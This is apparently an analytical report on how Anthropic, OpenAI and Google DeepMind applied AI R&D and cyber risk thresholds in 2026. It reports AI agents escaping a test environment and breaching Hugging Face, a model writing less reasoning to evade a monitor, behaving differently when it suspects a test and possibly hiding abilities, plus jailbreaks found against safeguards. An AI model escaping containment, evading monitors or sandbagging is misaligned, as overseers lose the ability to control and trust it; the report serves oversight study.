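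The precaution was timely as a decision about safeguards. Hong's results came out nine months after Opus 4 launched, and even then they did not rule out a doubling of success. A developer that had waited for them would have released several stronger models in the meantime without the extra protection.

Leaving the factual question unresolved is harder to defend. A new trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from a baseline of 6.6% would need roughly 600 novices, about four times as many as Active Site recruited. That would be expensive for a non-profit, but the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the first trial, and its member companies could afford a larger one.

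## What happened when tests could not rule out AI that speeds up AI research?

Anthropic found it hard to tell how much AI was speeding up its research, even though it could watch its own researchers at work. Developers cannot test weapons risks as directly, because they cannot let novices try to build a real weapon. In 2026 Anthropic changed both the wording of its AI research threshold and how it judged whether the threshold had been met, and in November it declared the threshold met.

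Developers set these thresholds because models may eventually do much of the work of building their successors. Each generation would then take less time to build than the last, leaving people less time to check a model before it helped build the next. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and train their successors without people.

### From replacing a junior researcher to doubling the pace

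In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold into two levels. It replaced both when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and has revised the wording twice since.

| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025, lower level (AI R&D-4) | AI can fully automate entry-level AI research work |
| March 2025, higher level | AI can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth in effective compute |
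| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
| April 2026 | The same, but "progress" explicitly means the capabilities of AI systems and not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly due in substantial part to AI |

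The July version also defines the normal pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, reports that Anthropic compares its current progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Anthropic must also think that progress is likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

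Anthropic clarified the February text in April because readers had pointed out that it could also mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would be a much lower bar.

Suppose a developer makes 10 units of progress in a normal year, 5 from training models with more computing power and 5 from better methods. Its researchers then become twice as productive, while its computing power grows as before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally. In that model, the gain from better methods grows with the square root of labour, so doubling productivity raises it from 5 units to about 7.1 (5 × √2). The year's total is 12.1 units, only 21% more than before. To double its progress to 20 units, the developer would need 15 units from better methods, three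 times as many as before, which would require its researchers to be nine times as productive.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, estimates the required productivity gain at four to nine times. She thinks it may be closer to ten times after some months at the faster pace, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, slightly more than doubling output would speed up overall progress in the example by little more than a fifth.

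### The verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it still had to decide whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Its automated tests helped little because Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of them that they could not show its limits. On one test, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up. A result like that shows great skill at a task with a clear measure of success, but a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth working on and notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

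Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer, "unlikely", meant a chance of less than 50%, and five people initially chose a higher one. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

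Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But the company acknowledged that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### What METR found wrong with the survey

Anthropic used the same evidence in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It then gave METR additional private material and let METR review that part of the report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

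One problem was that someone who saw a 1% chance that the model met the threshold had to give the same answer as someone who saw a 45% chance. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. Anthropic had told staff at the start that it would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out, and had placed the main question under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But people may feel freer to give an unwelcome answer in a questionnaire than in a conversation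 with a colleague.

Anthropic also wrongly counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered.

Anthropic's argument would have had a gap even with a perfect survey. The company reasoned that risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically long before full automation, for example by writing all the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the overall direction. METR also wanted evidence for Anthropic's assumption that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology.

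METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

Anthropic responded to the criticism by sharing more information, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR expected it to correct the survey result in the public report. METR published two versions of its review in May, one on the original report and one that assumed the correction. In the second version, METR found no remaining problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still objected to the reasoning. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but did not, and it requested no redactions. METR still said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

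### Safeguards without a concession

If Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, the RSP would have required an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, alongside its statement that the model had not crossed the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed that report too, with access to an unredacted version.

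Anthropic had acted in biology because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In AI research, it stated that the model was below the threshold and described the extra report as a way to avoid relying solely on that judgement. The public got much the same document as it would have if Anthropic had decided the threshold was crossed. But that decision would have made the report a requirement of the RSP, whereas it now depended on a promise made at a product launch.

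On 24 February, two weeks after publishing the determination, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a doubling of the pace of progress. The new wording has the advantage of covering the kind of acceleration that METR said the February argument had missed. But it also meant that Anthropic no longer had to answer the question it had found so hard. Under the July wording, a model that could replace every junior researcher, but not the senior ones, would reach the threshold only if it also helped to double the pace of progress.

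### A factor just below two

To apply the new threshold, Anthropic has to measure how fast its models are improving. One of its measures is AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. The company can compare how fast the score rose in different periods.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models up to 15 July. In the public version, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. The company was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had been a key reason the faster pace continued.

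Anthropic had been less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes from the version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate of the acceleration just below a factor of two and thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

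The estimate of 1.97 is below two, but the data are far too uncertain for such a small gap to mean anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's verdict was therefore defensible, but its public report should have mentioned the doubt.

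When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it again found no sustained doubling of the pace. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the model's system card. That estimate has no upper limit, so it does not show that the pace had stayed below double.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR also investigated more broadly, with access to internal test scores and interviews with researchers. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

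Part of the evidence came from three models that Anthropic had not released. People who could see only the released models had less reason to think progress had accelerated. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. She gives a wider range for the overall acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times.

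Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to the tenfold gain that Cotra's model requires for a sustained doubling. But the figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in May that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work.

Cotra concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The numbers support her view but don't prove it, because the interval extends well below two. METR also used a different comparison from the one in Anthropic's policy. It compared progress since October 2025 with progress just before then, when AI may already have been helping. Compared with a period without that help, the acceleration could be greater than 1.9, or smaller if Anthropic had once sustained an unusually fast pace without AI.

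The condition about the cause is easier to meet. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. But the 80% figure is METR's judgement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because helping competitors accelerate would increase the danger the threshold is meant to address. However, the redactions also mean that outsiders have to trust METR on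 what causes the speed-up. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against the RSP.

### The filings of November 2026

Anthropic disclosed its next determination in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it can sell shares to the American public. It filed the statement on 26 October and amended it twice in November. Zinner quotes the changes.

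In the original filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It said it had not based the determination on what it had observed from current models.

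The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also judged that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers.

These statements are consistent because the system card concerns one model, the filing concerns how fast the company expects to improve its models, and the policy allows Anthropic to reach the threshold through either a single model or the overall pace. Counting expectations makes sense because test scores show that progress has accelerated only after researchers have finished the work that produced them. A company that waits for the scores will therefore act late. Anthropic had just told investors that it had missed an acceleration in this way before.

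But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR says redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic disclosed the determination in an amendment to its prospectus. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the same amendment set a price range of $70 to $78 a share.

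### What the determination triggered

The determination did not require Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models, because the February rewrite of its policy had dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. In a reply that Zvi published, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The policy instead sets out plans for this threshold.

The most distinctive is a state that Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", in which the company would record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. This responds to the risk, described in Anthropic's filing, that as Claude does more of the work, people may lose sight of processes that then become hard to understand or control.

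Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals people intend. Some checks examine a model's internal workings, and others try to provoke bad behaviour. The company wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its reward programmes combined. It would describe its progress in risk reports, which outside reviewers may examine.

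According to Luisa Rodriguez, Anthropic planned to have monitoring of its own development and protections against theft in place by the time it reached the threshold. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to them on its own.

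### The delayed training run and the 14-day rule

On 30 November, Amodei announced two measures that slow the company down. Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable.

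Amodei said Anthropic had decided on the delay "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", Reuters reported. He said it was not a response to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. He wanted time to better protect the model weights and improve the models' alignment, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. His stated reasons did not include the 10 November determination, although the work overlaps with the plans for that threshold.

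Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had meanwhile moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

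He described the 14-day rule as a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The rule does not apply to research on security, alignment and safety once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use. Its effect on the pace of self-improvement is probably modest. The three unreleased models in METR's assessment finished training between July and October, roughly four to six weeks apart. At that rate, a 14-day wait would keep each new model out of capabilities research for a third to a half of the time it was the newest. But researchers could keep using its predecessor during the wait, so they would only go without the new model's improvements for two weeks.

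Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. If the law covered every model in the series and development continued at the same rate, each model would have a successor before researchers could use it to improve future models. That would interrupt the feedback between generations far more than Anthropic's own rule does. Amodei argues that such limits have to be law because one company that ignored them could put everyone at risk.

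### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind judged their own models

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level requires either an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or a sustained acceleration in which OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024.

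| Developer | AI research threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pace of progress doubles, substantially because of AI | Met in November 2026, on expected progress; Mythos 5.2 itself judged below |
| OpenAI | High: a capable research engineer as assistant for every researcher | GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) below High |
| Google DeepMind | Significant acceleration of AI research; in 2024, a tripling of algorithmic progress was the example | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) below the alert threshold, under a later version of the framework |

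The three thresholds are not equally demanding. If a good assistant roughly doubles what each researcher can do, OpenAI's High level corresponds to the first step in the example above, where overall progress rises by only 21%. Google DeepMind's example of tripled algorithmic progress corresponds to the last step, where gains from better methods triple and the overall pace doubles. On those assumptions, a company that met Anthropic's threshold would also have met Google DeepMind's original example, and would have passed OpenAI's High level long before.

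The verdicts in the table therefore don't show that Anthropic's research had accelerated more than its competitors'. The OpenAI and Google models predate Anthropic's determination by at least nine months, and METR assessed only Anthropic. In November 2026, The Indian Express reported that OpenAI saw itself as "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but this is a development goal, not a determination under OpenAI's framework.

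## What did developers do as models reached the top cyber levels?

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. Less than seven months later, it declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. Because Critical safeguards also apply during development, OpenAI had to decide how much of its research to stop. Google's Gemini models had set off cyber alerts earlier, but Google judged that they had not reached the danger threshold.

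### GPT-5.3-Codex, the first High rating

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as High if the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for software flaws that real attackers could use. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card of November 2025, OpenAI judged that coding model to be below High but expected its models to cross the threshold soon.

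GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass all three of the company's early-warning tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Solve puzzles at the level of a security professional | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Exploit flaws in web applications consistently | 87% | 90% |
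| Cyber Range | Carry out whole attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI regarded passing all three as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High but, as it had done in biology, treated it as High because it could not rule this out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less careful, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

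Judging by these tests, OpenAI was cautious in rating GPT-5.3-Codex High. It had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because that model was not consistent enough, and it used CVE-Bench to test consistency. The newer model raised the CVE-Bench score only from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the rise amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The Cyber Range result is stronger evidence of improvement. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor at simulated network attacks (86% against 68%) but no better at finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%). It solved none of Irregular's longer attack scenarios.

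The safeguards resembled those for biology, with trained refusals, a two-stage monitor and a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to riskier functions. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, while the UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such jailbreaks were hard to find and that users who found one would still face detection and bans.

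### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

The 2025 blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber is the only category in that year's framework that triggers safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards protect against harmful actions by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research.

Five days after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. The group said that the High rating required these safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment. It also said that OpenAI had broken California's new law by not following its own published framework. The group's later account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, lists the case under "Evading the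 rules".

OpenAI told Fortune that the group had misread the framework, though it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had already said in the system card that it had "recently realized" readers might think every High cyber model needed the safeguards for internal use. It had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI disclosed this reading before anyone complained, but on the day it released the first model to which the rule applied.

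The reading makes some sense, because a model could hardly sabotage its developer's research if it could not sustain a long effort alone. But OpenAI also wrote that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes. It had treated the model as High in cyber because it could not rule out that level, but it held that the safeguards were unnecessary because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. It also acknowledged that its internal monitoring, which reviewed activity only after the fact, would not be an adequate safeguard for internal use.

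A similar complaint might now have to rest on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to serve as its framework under the California law. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework only in some areas.

### The Hugging Face incident

The danger those safeguards address became real five months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a breach that lasted days, and 15 states demanded an explanation. In the coalition's letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to check that the test environment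 was actually isolated. An agent had used a software vulnerability to escape and reach the internet.

Testing a model without its safeguards carries an extra danger in cyber, because a capable model may attack real systems. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which means its customers' use of the models was better protected than its own research.

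No model had an official Critical rating at the time. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest released model, as High. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards that the Midas Project had asked about in February. OpenAI later conceded that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

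According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's law, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

### What "Critical" means, and what it required

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before. It said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

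A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's maker) for "many hardened real-world critical systems" (those with strong defences). It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out entire attacks of a new kind on "hardened targets" when told only the general goal.

Sources differ on what the framework required at this point. Fortune (2026) wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development to give it time to work out further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a duty to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says only that the level "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release".

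This vagueness arose partly because OpenAI had not finished the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that when OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had to work out the safeguards while it was already developing the model that needed them.

### What OpenAI stopped

Some work on Astra continued throughout, but OpenAI halted the work that did not meet its new rules. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

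| Date in 2026 | Work stopped or held back | Work that continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Runs in research clusters where frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Code execution by a more limited and secure route |
| 7 August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet the stricter security rules | Work with Astra that met them |
| Announced 18 August | RL training of the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run; many other Astra workloads | Smaller-scale training and tests |
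| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest RL run, under new safety and security requirements |

It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI did because of the threshold. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, though the incident had made them more urgent. But OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused training for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to make its training infrastructure more secure, so the incident seems to be the main reason for the pause. The threshold more clearly explains the measures specific to Astra, such as encrypting saved copies of the model and monitoring every use of it with tools.

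OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, declared on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical, and released the model on 3 September. The precaution of 7 August affected the company's research, but the formal determination came when most of the safeguards were ready and did not by itself stop any further work. If OpenAI had waited for certainty before acting, it could have continued the riskier work for most of August.

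### The cost of watching the models

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company had built. Fast detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive investigators. The investigators check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

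OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The combined hour is short compared with the 12 hours or more that Astra needed for its hardest attacks in tests, but a model could still do a lot of damage in that time.

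OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If a developer monitored half of its inference, monitoring would take compute equal to 10% of its inference compute, and a smaller share of its total computing power. OpenAI also wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no figure.

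### The evidence that Astra had reached Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a JavaScript engine into attacks. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that this score might be inflated, because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. On this version, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

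| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software of the kinds OpenAI uses in its own systems | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| The hardest of those challenges | Irregular | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
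| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The tests closest to the definition used real, widely deployed software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to attack the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. It also exploited unknown flaws to take control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

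Irregular's results were less clear. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular "observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI also let Astra use up to 64 sub-agents and search the web, while Irregular tested it without internet access.

Despite this disagreement, OpenAI declared the threshold met, without the qualifier "cannot rule out". The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only two in detail, so it could have avoided the determination by requiring more targets. It could also have taken Irregular's finding as decisive. On 22 September it released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treated as High.

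### The argument for releasing it

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It argued that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same standard it had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex at the lower level. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided. They had to consider both misuse by people and harmful actions the model might take by itself.

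OpenAI relied on refusals, monitoring and restricted access to prevent misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise them. Four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and added further protections in response.

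OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions off for ordinary users. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch Astra could do defensive work such as reviewing code for weaknesses, but would not create exploits. A small group of testers got access to more advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend these to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests, Astra completed 92% of requests for a demonstration exploit under Daybreak Blue, compared with 2.4% under ordinary access. The released model therefore still has the dangerous ability, and the public's safety depends on the safeguards and on OpenAI's decisions about who gets the advanced functions.

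The most relevant evidence about the model's own behaviour came from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a tempting target in the surrounding systems. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack that target in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far.

That result is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable everywhere.

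If Astra did misbehave, OpenAI would depend partly on monitors that read its reasoning, and these work less well on Astra than on its predecessor. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the target and told it that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra wrote less reasoning. The monitor then caught fewer of the attacks, although another monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught all of them. OpenAI also found that if the model tried to hide its abilities in a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A model that did this could appear to be below thresholds in biology or AI research as well as in cyber. Astra did these things mostly when OpenAI told it to, and there is no evidence that it did them on its own to escape a determination.

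The UK's AI Security Institute concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent, and made no claim about whether monitors would catch the model overall. OpenAI released Astra with that question unanswered. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the company took the trend seriously and was still investigating. The company also extended its monitoring of tool use to customers' work, but acknowledged that the model could do harm before the monitor intervened.

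OpenAI had good evidence that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in the situations it tested. But Astra was also much better at attacking, so being safer than its predecessor does not show that it was safe enough. OpenAI had not set a standard for Critical safeguards in advance, so outsiders could not check whether Astra met one.

### Anthropic's restriction without a threshold

Anthropic had already restricted a model over its cyber abilities in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners but not to the public. No formal threshold required this, as the RSP had none for cyber-attacks. Anthropic could therefore impose or lift the restriction without determining whether the model had crossed a threshold.

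OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all limited their strongest cyber functions to approved users, though they had taken different positions on thresholds. OpenAI had declared a threshold met, Google said only that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching one, and Anthropic had none to apply. The Critical level made less difference to users than it did inside OpenAI, where it gave the company a published reason to interrupt work on a model long before release.

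Anthropic did not think it needed such a pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for one. This was a bold claim because Anthropic had disclosed a breakout similar to OpenAI's only days after the Hugging Face incident, as The Next Web reports. Anthropic may have fixed the problem by then, but its policy contained no cyber threshold for judging whether the fix was enough.

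## Which thresholds and risk categories were reworded or dropped?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all changed their definitions of a dangerous model since their first frameworks. They dropped some risk categories, added others and rewrote several biology and cyber thresholds. Some of the revisions came shortly before the release of an important model. OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3 and o4-mini, and Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework two months before Gemini 3 Pro.

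### Persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion alongside CBRN weapons, cyber-attacks and model autonomy. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, the o1 models, o3-mini and deep research Medium for persuasion, which meant roughly that they could write content as convincing as ordinary human-written media. None reached High, the level at which OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before release.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its framework. The new version covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It argued that many of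 the problems with persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and said it would address them through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

This reasoning is weakest in its definition of harm. A campaign that used AI to swing a national election could do enormous damage without killing anyone or causing a measurable economic loss, and the definition would exclude it however persuasive the model was. OpenAI's other measures don't cover this case, because none sets a level of persuasive ability at which the company would hold a model back. In OpenAI's favour, a campaign's success depends on its reach and audience as well as the quality of the writing, so testing the model alone gives little information about the harm.

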